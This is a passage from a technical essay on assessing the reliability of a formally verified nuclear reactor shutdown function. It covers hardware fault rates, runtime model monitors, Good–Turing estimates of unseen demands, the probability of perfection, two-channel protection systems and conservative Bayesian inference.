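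The estimate should also count faults rather than errors, because one faulty cell can produce an error every time the computer reads it. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder and Pinheiro, 2009) reports 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours for every megabit of memory. Using that figure as the fault rate in the formula would make almost any computer seem too unreliable to use.

The formula assumes a constant rate. Siddiqua, Sridharan and colleagues found no sign of ageing in a system monitored for five years, which supports the assumption over that period, but the reactor will run for 40. One of the two manufacturers in the study by Beigi and colleagues also had a high rate of early failures. Hales mentions altitude as a factor in memory errors, presumably because of cosmic rays. Boixaderas and colleagues found no link between cosmic rays and errors in two systems near sea level, so altitude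 may matter less than people expect, but they recommend repeating the analysis higher up.

The table is pessimistic in treating every uncorrectable fault as hidden and disabling. Many such faults would crash the computer, and a well-designed protection system orders a shutdown when that happens. But processors can also give wrong results without any warning. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres has manufacturing defects that cause such errors. In tests on two types of processor, the median defective chip gave a wrong output about once every 1,200 hours.

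How much this adds to the pfd depends on how long a wrong output lasts. If the function recalculates everything each second, an error is very unlikely to coincide with a demand. If an error could corrupt the stored pressure limit until a monthly restart, a defective chip would leave the function disabled about a quarter of the time. With one chip in a thousand defective, that adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the pfd, which is more than the whole target.

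### Assumptions that engineers can monitor

A proof about a physical system is only as reliable as its model of the physics. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example that renaming the file of a verified bouncing-ball model to "car" does not make a car safer. One remedy is to check the model against measurements while the system runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives these checks from the verified model and proves them correct.

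The running example is a water tank. Suppose it holds 100 litres and its controller runs at least every 10 seconds. To prevent an overflow, the verified controller never chooses an inflow greater than the remaining space divided by 10 seconds. With 90 litres in the tank, the limit is 1 litre per second. If the controller chooses 0.5 litres per second, the model predicts 95 litres after 10 seconds. A reading of 98 litres would show that something does not fit the model, perhaps a leaking valve or a bad sensor, while there is still time to close the inlet. An alarm that checked only for overflow would go off too late to prevent it.

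ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The model monitor compares the last two measurements with what the model allows, with some tolerance for simplified physics.
- The controller monitor checks that each command is one the verified controller could have given. This lets engineers use an unverified controller and override it when necessary.
- The prediction monitor checks that the next command would remain safe even if the physics deviated from the model by a stated amount.

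If a monitor detects a violation, a verified fallback takes over. As long as the checks succeed, the safety proof applies to the current run. The guarantee requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model, because the monitors can check the system only when it takes measurements.

Some quantities cannot be measured directly. When a car's wheels slip, for example, its controller has a record of the acceleration it commanded but no measurement of the acceleration the car achieved. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to such cases by inferring the missing quantity from others, within stated limits on sensor error. The monitor also has to run correctly on a real computer. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proof to executable code, so the main thing left to check at runtime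 is whether the physical model matches reality.

Monitoring provides data even when it detects no violations. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, the formula for failure-free tests applies, and a violation-free period of length *t* bounds the rate at about 3/*t* with 95% confidence. After ten years without a violation, the upper bound is 0.3 violations per year. If each violation lasted an hour and violations were independent of demands, the chance that one coincided with a given demand would be at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁵.

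Violations of the model are probably related to demands, because an accident that triggers a demand also puts the plant in conditions where the model is least reliable. The relevant evidence is therefore what the monitors recorded during demands, and at one demand a year there would be only ten. Ten demands without a violation would lower the upper bound on the chance of a violation during a demand only to 26%. Simulated demands can't replace the missing evidence, because a simulator uses its designers' model of the plant and may reproduce that model's mistakes.

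### When demands in use differ from those in testing

Simulated demands do provide evidence about the program, provided they resemble the demands it will meet. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how much of that evidence survives if the mixture changes. They divide demands into classes, such as different types of plant accident. If class *i* had *n*ᵢ tests without a failure and makes up a share *p*ᵢ of demands in use, then at confidence 1 − *α*

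pfd ≤ the largest value of (*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) × ln(1/*α*).

The bound is based on the worst case for the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. At 95% confidence, the formula needs at least three tests in that class. When the tests match the operational profile, *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is the same for every class and the formula reduces to the usual 3/*n*.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes of demand, which bounds its probability of failure per demand at 1.0 × 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. Only six of those tests, or 0.2%, come from the rarest class. If that class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 5.1 × 10⁻² by the formula, or 4.0 × 10⁻² by exact calculation. The exact figure comes from the six tests, which cannot rule out a 39% failure probability within the class at the same confidence level, and 10.2% of 39% is 4.0%. The bound rises even though the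 program is unchanged, because most of the tests are no longer relevant.

The repair takes fairly few extra tests. With 300 more tests of the rare class, the worst bound for a shift of this size falls to 2.2 × 10⁻³. It stays above 1.0 × 10⁻³ because demands might instead shift towards another class, which had 234 tests. Adding 300 tests to every class restores the bound to 1.0 × 10⁻³. The same reasoning applies to monitoring, with hours in place of tests, so ten years of steady running provide little evidence about start-up.

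This method requires a complete list of classes. The system could fail on every demand in an untested class, so that class's whole share of the demands counts towards the probability of failure on demand (pfd). If a class is missing from the list, nobody can know its share.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Two discoveries about ordinary computers show how large an omission can be. Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, is a way to change memory without writing to it. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. Rapidly opening and closing one row tens of thousands of times can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits. Proofs about programs, including seL4's, had assumed that memory keeps its contents until the program changes them. An attacker who flips the right bit can break the separation that seL4's proofs guarantee between programs.

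Spectre, published in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time by guessing which instructions come next. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its cache, a small fast memory. By timing later memory accesses, an attacker can work out secrets that the discarded instructions touched. Developers of cryptographic libraries had proved that the sequence of instructions and memory accesses in their code did not depend on secrets, but those proofs covered only the instructions that the program was supposed to execute. For the shutdown function, Rowhammer is more worrying than Spectre because it can change a result, while Spectre only reveals information.

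Once people know about an omission, they can start to measure it. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) tested 212 memory chips for Rowhammer in *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)*. Manufacturers do not disclose how much disturbance a row can withstand, and the limit changes unpredictably over time. In one module, a single round of tests missed 48% of the flipped bits. For a system with basic error correction and protection based on one measurement per row, Olgun and colleagues predict an uncorrectable error every 14,200 to 102,000 hours, depending on the module. Periodic checks and wider safety margins for weak rows raise the worst case to 18.4 million hours, or about 2,100 years. A shutdown computer that runs only its own code is unlikely to access the same rows often enough to disturb their neighbors, so its error rate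 should be much lower.

None of this would have helped an assessor in 2013. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, does estimate the chance of meeting something new. If a log of *n* observations contains *f*₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is

*f*₁/*n*.

We can estimate the chance that the next demand is of a new kind as *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of demands in the log and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appear only once. If we remove each demand in turn, its kind is missing from the rest of the log in exactly *f*₁ of the *n* cases. Suppose 20 similar reactors have recorded 200 demands in ten years, and six kinds appear only once. The chance that the next demand is of a new kind is then about 3%, although with only six such kinds the estimate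 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The method assumes that past and future observations are independent draws from the same distribution. Attackers violate this assumption because they choose what happens. A log of ordinary computing from before 2018 could have covered billions of hours without a Spectre attack, but it would not have helped predict what happened after Spectre was published. Reactor accidents are more like random draws, but ageing equipment changes the distribution, and a flood can cause several new events at once. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the events. If they describe all 200 demands in enough detail, every one is unique and the estimate is 100%.

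### How much of the doubt comes from data

Hardware faults now have measured rates and belong in the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Monitoring can bound how often known assumptions fail in conditions the plant has already experienced. The original 5 × 10⁻³ then covers what the environment model omits, including the kind of event that Prokop's teams judged nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

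The Good–Turing estimate gives each demand a 3% chance of being of a new kind, so the expected number of such demands at the plant over 40 years is 1.2. Most would probably not undermine the safety claim, since an unfamiliar accident can still raise pressure or temperature in a way the function handles. But a doubt as low as 5 × 10⁻³ requires the strong judgement that no more than about one new kind in 240 can defeat the function.

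For evidence, engineers could check how the function would have handled each kind of demand in the log. If there are 30 kinds and it would have handled them all, the share of kinds that would defeat it is below about 10% at 95% confidence, provided the new kinds resemble the old ones. That evidence supports a doubt no lower than about 12%, and using 12% instead of 0.5% would raise the bound on the probability that the safety claim is false from 0.049 to 0.164. Justifying 0.5% requires an argument from engineering judgement, for example that any accident capable of damaging the fuel must first push one of the two readings past its limit.

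## From the probability of perfection to a probability of failure

The doubt about the shutdown function is the probability that it can fail on some demand the plant can produce. The regulator's limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to how often it fails. Researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have worked out how to get from the first to the second. They treat never failing as a property that a system either has or lacks, and assign a probability to the system having it.

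A system is perfect if it never fails in a given environment, however long it runs. The probability of non-perfection, or pnp, is an assessor's probability that a system is not perfect.

Littlewood and Rushby chose the word "perfection" over "correctness" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, whereas perfection concerns only critical failures. A shutdown function that writes the wrong time in its log is incorrect but may be perfect. A function that correctly implements a specification with the wrong pressure limit is not perfect, so a proof of correctness is only evidence for perfection.

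Perfection also differs from high reliability. A program that fails once in 10¹² demands is not perfect, even though it would practically never fail in a plant's lifetime. Perfection depends only on which demands can occur, whereas a pfd also depends on how often each kind occurs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that a claim of perfection can therefore carry over to a new use of the product, as long as the range of demands and the required responses stay the same.

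To claim that the shutdown function orders a shutdown in time on every demand, as long as the hardware works, is to claim perfection. The sum of the doubts is therefore an upper bound on the function's pnp. That sum was 0.015 with the original figures, 0.049 with the middle estimate for the specification, and 0.164 when the doubt about the environment model was estimated only from the log of past demands. Unless otherwise stated, the calculations below use 0.015, so their results are at the favourable end of the range.

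### The missing factor

A perfect system cannot fail, so only imperfect ones contribute to the probability of failure:

pfd = *P*(not perfect) × *P*(fails on a demand | not perfect)

With a pnp of 0.015, the shutdown function meets the limit of 10⁻⁴ if an imperfect version would fail on no more than one demand in 150. That maximum falls to one in 490 with a pnp of 0.049, and to one in 1,640 with a pnp of 0.164.

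The pfd in this formula is the assessor's probability that the next demand ends in failure, which mixes chance with ignorance. The function either never fails or fails at some unknown rate, perhaps once in 150 demands. A regulator may care about the difference. Strigini and Povyakalo describe avionics software that has a 90% chance of being perfect but would fail on 1% of flights if it were not. They expect that nobody would accept it without evidence that, if imperfect, it would fail less often than that.

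### Surviving a whole lifetime

Perfection is most useful for claims about long periods. As Bertolino and Strigini showed, a system can get through *n* demands in two ways: by being perfect, or by being imperfect and lucky. So

*P*(no failure in *n* demands) ≥ *P*(perfect),

whatever *n* is. A small pfd gives no such guarantee. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, work out what it takes to be 99% sure that a system will never fail in service. If it will meet 100 demands, the pfd has to be about 10⁻⁴. For 1,000 demands it has to be 10⁻⁵, and for 10,000 demands 10⁻⁶. A 99% probability of perfection is enough for all three.

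For a single reactor, the pfd gives the stronger assurance. With a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴, the probability of no failure in 40 demands is 0.996, while a pnp of 0.015 guarantees only that it is at least 0.985. Beyond about 150 demands, the pnp gives the stronger assurance. If 20 identical reactors ran the same function for 40 years, they would produce 800 demands, and a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would give a 92% chance that no demand ended in failure. With the pnp, the chance would still be at least 98.5%.

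The inequality gives no information about how likely the system is to fail if it is imperfect. Bertolino and Strigini mention two systems built to very high standards. The first version of the Space Shuttle's software had a bug that appeared in more than one in a hundred start-ups, and the guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to fail on its mission. One realistic test would have exposed the Ariane fault, so even someone who trusts a proof has good reason to run a few such tests.

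### What failure-free demands add

Suppose an assessor gives perfection a probability *p*, and the system then handles *r* demands without a failure. If an imperfect system would have a pfd of *q*, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it also survives the next *n*:

[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ʳ⁺ⁿ] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ʳ]

Nobody knows *q*, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that makes the result smallest, which is never at either extreme. If *q* were close to 1, an imperfect system would have failed already, so the clean record would practically prove perfection. If *q* were close to 0, an imperfect system would hardly ever fail. The worst case is an imperfect system that fails rarely enough to have survived so far but often enough to fail soon.

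In practice, an assessor's uncertainty about *q* would be spread over many values, but no spread gives a worse result than the worst single value. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that for any spread there is a single value of *q* with the same probability of surviving the past *r* demands and no higher probability of surviving both those and the next *n*. Replacing the spread with that value leaves the denominator of the fraction unchanged and cannot increase the numerator.

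When *r* and *n* are equal, the minimum works out at 2√*p*/(1 + √*p*). For the shutdown function, with *p* = 0.985 and 40 clean demands behind it, the chance of surviving 40 more is therefore at least 0.996, up from 0.985 with no experience. The worst *q* in this case is about 1.7%. The table gives the largest possible chance of at least one failure in the next 40 demands:

| pnp before any demands | No experience | After 40 clean demands | After 1,000 clean demands |
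|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1.5% | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 0.049 | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| 0.164 | 16.4% | 4.5% | 0.26% |

A pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ would give 0.40%. Even with the most favourable pnp, a plant with one demand a year would have to run for its whole planned life to reach that level. In practice, the clean demands must therefore come from tests that follow the operational profile. A thousand clean demands are enough in every row.

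With *n* = 1, the formula also gives the pfd, the chance of failing on the next demand. The pfd falls to 10⁻⁴ after 56 clean demands if the pnp is 0.015, after 186 if the pnp is 0.049, and after about 670 if the pnp is 0.164. An assessor who assigned no probability to perfection, and initially considered every pfd from 0 to 1 equally likely, would need about 10,000. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief in perfection, so it is only as well justified as that belief.

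Using a prior that looks pessimistic instead of the worst case can understate the risk. If the assessor assumes that an imperfect function is equally likely to have any pfd from 0 to 1, it would fail half the time on average. 40 clean demands then nearly rule out imperfection, and the estimated chance of a failure in the next 40 drops to 0.02%, about a twentieth of the true worst case.

A single failure invalidates the argument, because the probability of perfection drops to zero and the worst case for *q* becomes very bad. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a merit. When a supposedly faultless safety system fails, engineers normally take it out of service and look for the cause, and nobody keeps relying on the old argument.

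### Adding a second channel

A plant can also have two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. Sizewell B has a software system of about 100,000 lines of code, which nobody thought could plausibly be called faultless, and a much simpler hard-wired system. This arrangement prompted Littlewood and Rushby's work.

Multiplying the two pfds gives the wrong figure for the system because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³, and the product is 10⁻⁶. But even if the channels fail independently of each other on the hard demands, both fail on 1 in 100 of them, so the system's pfd is 10⁻⁴. In general, the system's pfd is the product plus the covariance of the two channels' difficulty, which measures how far the same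 demands are hard for both. Measuring that covariance is about as difficult as measuring the system's pfd directly.

Now suppose that channel A is an ordinary system with a known pfd, and channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby argue as follows:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail on it.
2. Channel B can fail only if it is imperfect. So whenever the system fails, A has failed on that demand and B is imperfect.
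3. An imperfect B might still handle a demand that defeats A. Assuming that it never does can only make the estimate too high.
4. Whether B is imperfect was already a fixed fact when its developers finished it, and it is the same fact on every demand. Learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that the next random demand is one that defeats A. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

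This gives

pfd of the system ≤ pfd of A × pnp of B.

Multiplying two pfds goes wrong at step 4, because learning that B fails on a demand makes it more likely that the demand is a hard one. Imperfection is a property of B, not of the demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, picture two urns, one containing all the demands the plant might produce and the other all the programs that B's developers might have written. Drawing an imperfect program from the second urn does not affect which demand is drawn from the first.

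Suppose the reactor's owners make the verified shutdown function channel B and add a conventional channel A with a pfd of 10⁻³, which a few thousand tests can support. The system's pfd is then at most 10⁻³ × 0.015 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly seven times below the regulator's limit. A pnp of 0.049 raises the bound to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is still within the limit, but a pnp of 0.164 raises it to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is too high.

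Assessors of a system with two fallible channels sometimes choose deliberately pessimistic pfds for the channels and multiply them. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, describes this as hoping that the pessimism outweighs the dependence. The pessimism may not be enough. For example, if only 0.2% of demands are hard but each channel fails on half of them, both pfds are 10⁻³. Making each pfd ten times worse gives a product of 10⁻⁴, but the system really fails on 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands.

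The assumption in step 3 is safe for setting a bound in advance, but it can give unreasonable results when the model is updated with evidence. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that after failures of channel A alone, the model can predict with certainty that the system is perfect. If an imperfect B always fails when A does, then B must be perfect if it works even once when A fails. That conclusion is unreasonable, so an assessor whose channel A has started to fail needs a different model. Popov's model uses separate records for each channel, and he shows that ignoring those records can make predictions too optimistic even when nothing has failed.

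### When doubts about the two channels go together

Step 4 treats the pfd of A and the pnp of B as known numbers, but an assessor is unsure of both, and the doubts may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misread the requirements, the assessor will wonder whether B's developers did too.

For example, suppose it is equally likely that everyone understood the reactor or that everyone misunderstood it. If they understood it, A's pfd is 0.0005 and B's pnp is 0.005. If they misunderstood it, the figures are 0.0015 and 0.025. The averages are 10⁻³ and 0.015, as before, but the average of the two products is 2 × 10⁻⁵, a third higher than the product of the averages.

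Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability *C* that a common fault defeats both channels, and to assume that the system always fails in that case. The bound becomes roughly *C* + (pfd of A × pnp of B). They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, based on a British nuclear guideline under which assessors cannot claim a lower figure for common faults. For the shutdown function this gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. *C* also limits what better verification can achieve. With a pfd of 10⁻³ for A and a pnp of 10⁻² for B, Littlewood and Rushby get 2 × 10⁻⁵. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* uses a pnp of 10⁻³, ten times lower, and the total only falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

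For the shutdown function, 10⁻⁵ looks too low. The middle estimate gave a 1.6% chance that the requirements omit something. If both teams worked from the same requirements, all of that doubt would be common to the two channels, and counting it as *C* would give a bound 160 times the regulator's limit. That bound is far too high, because an omission about one rare type of accident would not make both channels fail every time. But the calculation shows that a second channel built from the same requirements does little to reduce one of the largest remaining doubts. Prokop's advice to start independent versions from different requirements also applies here.

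Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid estimating how the two beliefs are related. They offer several bounds that hold whatever the relationship is, and the choice of bound makes a very large difference.

The simplest way to combine the two claims is to multiply their limits and add their doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% sure that B's pnp is below 10⁻², can be at least 90% sure that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷. This works because the product can exceed 10⁻⁷ only if at least one of the two figures exceeds its limit.

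The same beliefs are compatible with an average pfd of about 0.05, because the assessor has not said what happens in the remaining 5% of cases. In the worst case, the two doubts coincide, and A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. If the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is no worse than 10⁻³ and B's pnp is no worse than 0.1, the worst-case average falls to 10⁻⁵. So an assessor who reports only a confidence level leaves out the information that most affects the average.

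Someone who can state an average and a standard deviation for each figure can use a third bound. If *m* stands for the averages and *s* for the standard deviations, the average of the product is at most

√[(*m*_A² + *s*_A²)(*m*_B² + *s*_B²)].

If each standard deviation is as large as its average, the bound is twice the simple product. For the shutdown function, the bound is then 3 × 10⁻⁵, which still leaves a comfortable margin.

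### Shutting down for no reason

Either channel can shut the reactor down, so either can do it by mistake. Adding channel B makes missed shutdowns rarer but unnecessary ones more common. Over 40 years, the function has about 40 chances to miss a needed shutdown. If it checks its readings every second, it has about 1.3 billion chances to order an unnecessary one.

The pnp of 0.015 does not cover unnecessary shutdowns, because the claim behind it concerns only real demands, so the assessor needs a second pnp for them. Littlewood and Rushby multiply this second pnp by the rate at which an imperfect channel would cause unnecessary shutdowns, then weight the result by the severity of the consequences. Where a false alarm would have very serious consequences, they suggest that a monitoring channel may need a pnp for false alarms as low as 10⁻⁶. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would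 rarely raise a false alarm, a pnp of around 10⁻³ may be enough.

A false alarm can be dangerous. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data, so it triggered a reset when the aircraft actually rolled that fast. Designers who guard against false alarms can make a system miss real problems. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms.

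### Nearly perfect channels

Literal perfection is more than anyone needs. Zhao and colleagues call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is at most some tiny number ε. If channel B has a probability *u* of not being quasi-perfect, then

pfd of the system ≤ ε(1 − *u*) + pfd of A × *u*.

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect, in which the system cannot fail more often than B. The second term comes from the earlier argument.

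Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that a failure during the system's life is unlikely, which gives about 10⁻⁴ for a reactor with 100 lifetime demands. That value would be a poor choice here, because the first term would use up almost all of the regulator's limit. With ε at 10⁻⁶ and *u* at 0.015, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is close to the result for true perfection.

### Where a figure for pnp could come from

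For the shutdown function, the pnp came from adding up the doubts about the proof, the specification and the environment model. Zhao and colleagues look for statistical evidence instead, either from the program itself or from its predecessors.

Testing the program is a weak way to show that it is perfect. A 2015 paper considers an assessor who starts with a 90% belief in perfection and a 5% belief that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is worse than 0.001. However many tests the program passes, the worst-case belief in perfection never rises above 94.7%, because the other 5% of the initial belief may sit on a pfd too small for any test to reveal. If the assessor is willing to spread the belief in imperfection over a smooth curve with a single peak, 10,000 tests without a failure raise the belief in perfection to about 99.3%.

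This does not contradict Strigini and Povyakalo's result, in which failure-free demands helped a great deal. Tests cannot distinguish a perfect program from one with a very small pfd, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the program to survive 40 demands.

Quasi-perfection is also easier to establish than true perfection, but only when the number of tests is large compared with 1/ε. In the 2017 paper, Zhao and colleagues work through an example loosely based on Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, six of which never failed in testing. With ε at 10⁻⁶, ten million tests without a failure reduce the upper bound on the probability that a program is not quasi-perfect from 0.78 to 0.00014, while the bound on the probability that it is not perfect stays at 0.76. A thousand tests make little difference to either bound.

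The other source is the developers' record. On this view, pnp is how often a given way of working produces an imperfect program for a given kind of problem, so the team's earlier products are evidence about it. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) start with an assessor who is 95% confident that at least 90% of a team's products are perfect. They assume for simplicity that every imperfect product has a pfd of 0.001.

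| Earlier products without a failure | Demands on each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Adding products reduces the doubt much more than adding demands on each one. Once a product has survived 10,000 demands, a pfd of 0.001 is practically ruled out, and further demands add almost nothing. But if imperfect products had a pfd of 10⁻⁶, ten products with 10,000 demands each would leave the doubt at almost exactly 5%. Few organisations have built 50 similar safety systems, and formally verified ones are even rarer.

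### Whether perfection is ever a credible claim

Many engineers object that no software is perfect, and they are right about most software. Bertolino and Strigini agree that telephone exchanges and word processors have a negligible chance of perfection, but they think a probability above 90% is plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a limit, or for a proof that rules out one well-understood kind of failure. Even then, they warn, moderate trust is very hard to justify, because hardly anyone collects statistics on how often verification misses a fault. The specification data for the shutdown function had to come from benchmarks of small programming exercises, so the situation has not improved much since they wrote that in 1998.

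A claim that software fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is not obviously more believable than a claim that it is possibly perfect. Anyone who makes the first claim without the second accepts that the software probably has faults but insists that they almost never cause a failure. In their 2015 paper, Zhao and colleagues find it easier to believe that a simple design has no faults, since its developers had a real chance of getting it right. That argument is persuasive for a function that compares two readings with their limits, but much less so for 100,000 lines of code.

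A reviewer of the 2017 paper raised the more practical objection that assessors who refuse to state a complete prior, because they may have to answer for it in court, will be just as reluctant to state two or three points on one. Zhao and colleagues reply that their method at least requires less, and that an assessor who cannot supply even that should decline to make the claim. This is honest, but it means the method doesn't help where evidence is scarcest.

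The figures in the literature also look optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby consider a pnp between 0.01% and 1% credible for a simple, formally verified channel. All three estimates for the shutdown function are above that range, from 1.5% to 16%.

Part of the gap may arise because perfection is being claimed for too much. Littlewood and Rushby would not apply the word to the match between a sensor reading and the event it is meant to detect, because the quality of that match varies from one occasion to another. By that standard, the shutdown function can be perfect only at ordering a shutdown once a reading nears its limit. The probability that an accident damages the fuel without disturbing either reading is a matter of reliability, and it adds directly to the function's pfd. Even if none of the 200 demands logged at similar reactors was of that kind, the log would rule out only rates above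 1.5% at 95% confidence, and 1.5% is 150 times the regulator's limit. Channel A would therefore be more useful if it measured something other than temperature and pressure.

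## Making conservative claims from partial beliefs and failure-free tests

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior. For the shutdown function, the assessor would have to give a probability for every range of pfd between 0 and 1, including how much more likely a pfd between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ is than one between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Nobody has evidence that detailed. Using the original figures for doubt about the proof, the specification and the environment model, the assessor can conclude only that the chance that the function can fail at all is no more than 0.015. A function that never fails meets any limit, so the assessor can also be at least 98.5% confident that the shutdown function's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴.

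Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets an assessor start from only the few beliefs they can defend. The assessor considers every prior that fits those beliefs, updates each one on the test results, and reports the least favourable answer. Strigini and Povyakalo's worst case for a possibly perfect system is one such answer. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011) to check an argument they had met in real safety cases.

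### One belief and no tests

The argument came up during the licensing of Sizewell B. The reactor's software system originally needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the hard-wired system could support a stronger claim. Bishop and colleagues recall the reasoning as roughly that being reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴ made 10⁻³ cautious enough to treat as the true value.

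Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − *x* that the pfd is at most *y*, and has no other beliefs to offer. Their probability of a failure on the next demand is the average pfd over their prior, or the expected pfd. It is largest when every part of the prior sits as high as the stated belief allows. The confidence 1 − *x* then sits at *y*, and the doubt *x* sits at 1, which represents a system that fails every time. The expected pfd is therefore at most

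(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For the shutdown function this is 0.0151, about 150 times the regulator's limit. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt, and being equally confident of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁴ would only reduce it to 0.0150. A belief in 10⁻⁴ supports a claim of 10⁻³ only if the doubt is below about 9 × 10⁻⁴, which means about 99.91% confidence. The Sizewell argument could have been valid, but only with more confidence than "reasonably confident" suggests.

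The worst case for one quantity can be a poor guide to another. The assessor's belief guarantees a 98% chance of surviving 40 demands, because even in the worst case there is only a 1.5% probability that the function fails every time. Treating 0.0151 as the true pfd would give a chance of only 54%.

### What failure-free tests add

A system that fails every time cannot pass a test, so a single demand without failure rules out that worst case. Bishop and colleagues prove that after *n* such demands the worst prior still has only two points, with confidence 1 − *x* at *y* and doubt *x* at some value *z* below 1. As in Strigini and Povyakalo's proof, spreading the belief out on either side of *y* cannot make the result worse.

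With these two points, the expected pfd after the tests is

[(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)ⁿ*y* + *x*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*z*] / [(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)ⁿ + *x*(1 − *z*)ⁿ],

and the assessor uses the *z* that makes this largest. As with a possibly perfect system, the worst value is not at either extreme. The maximum is near *z* = *y* + 1/*n*, which gives a handy approximation when *n* is large:

expected pfd ≈ *y* + 0.37*x* / [(1 − *x*)*n*].

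For the shutdown function and 1,000 clean demands, the worst *z* is about 0.0011, or one failure in 900 demands. A system that bad has a 33% chance of passing all the tests, compared with 90% for a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The doubt therefore falls from 1.5% to about 0.55%, and the expected pfd falls from 0.0151 to 1.06 × 10⁻⁴. The table also gives the results for the two larger estimates of the doubt:

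| Doubt that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ | No tests | 100 clean demands | 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.0151 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.049 | 0.0491 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.19 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.164 | 0.164 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ |

Most of the reduction in these figures comes from the first hundred tests, but no number of tests brings any of them down to 10⁻⁴. The worst prior puts all the confidence at exactly *y*, so the expected pfd can never fall below *y*.

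There are two ways round this. One is to state the belief about a smaller pfd. The sum of the doubts covers any failure at all, so the assessor can be just as confident of 10⁻⁵ as of 10⁻⁴. The expected pfd then reaches 10⁻⁴ after 62 demands without a failure if the doubt is 0.015, after 207 if it is 0.049, and after about 750 if it is 0.164. An assessor who is equally confident that the system is perfect needs 56, 186 and 670 demands, so avoiding the word "perfect" requires only slightly more testing.

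The other way is to assign only part of the confidence to perfection. If the assessor is still 98.5% confident that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁴, but gives only a 10% probability that the system is perfect, the expected pfd after 1,000 clean demands is at most 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, just inside the regulator's limit. The bound falls to 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ if the probability of perfection is 50%, and to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ if it is 90%.

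### What a clean test has to show

These results hold only if the tests follow the operational profile and reveal every failure. If the mix of demands changes, old tests can become nearly irrelevant, though they may still provide some evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows this for driverless cars that move to a new environment.

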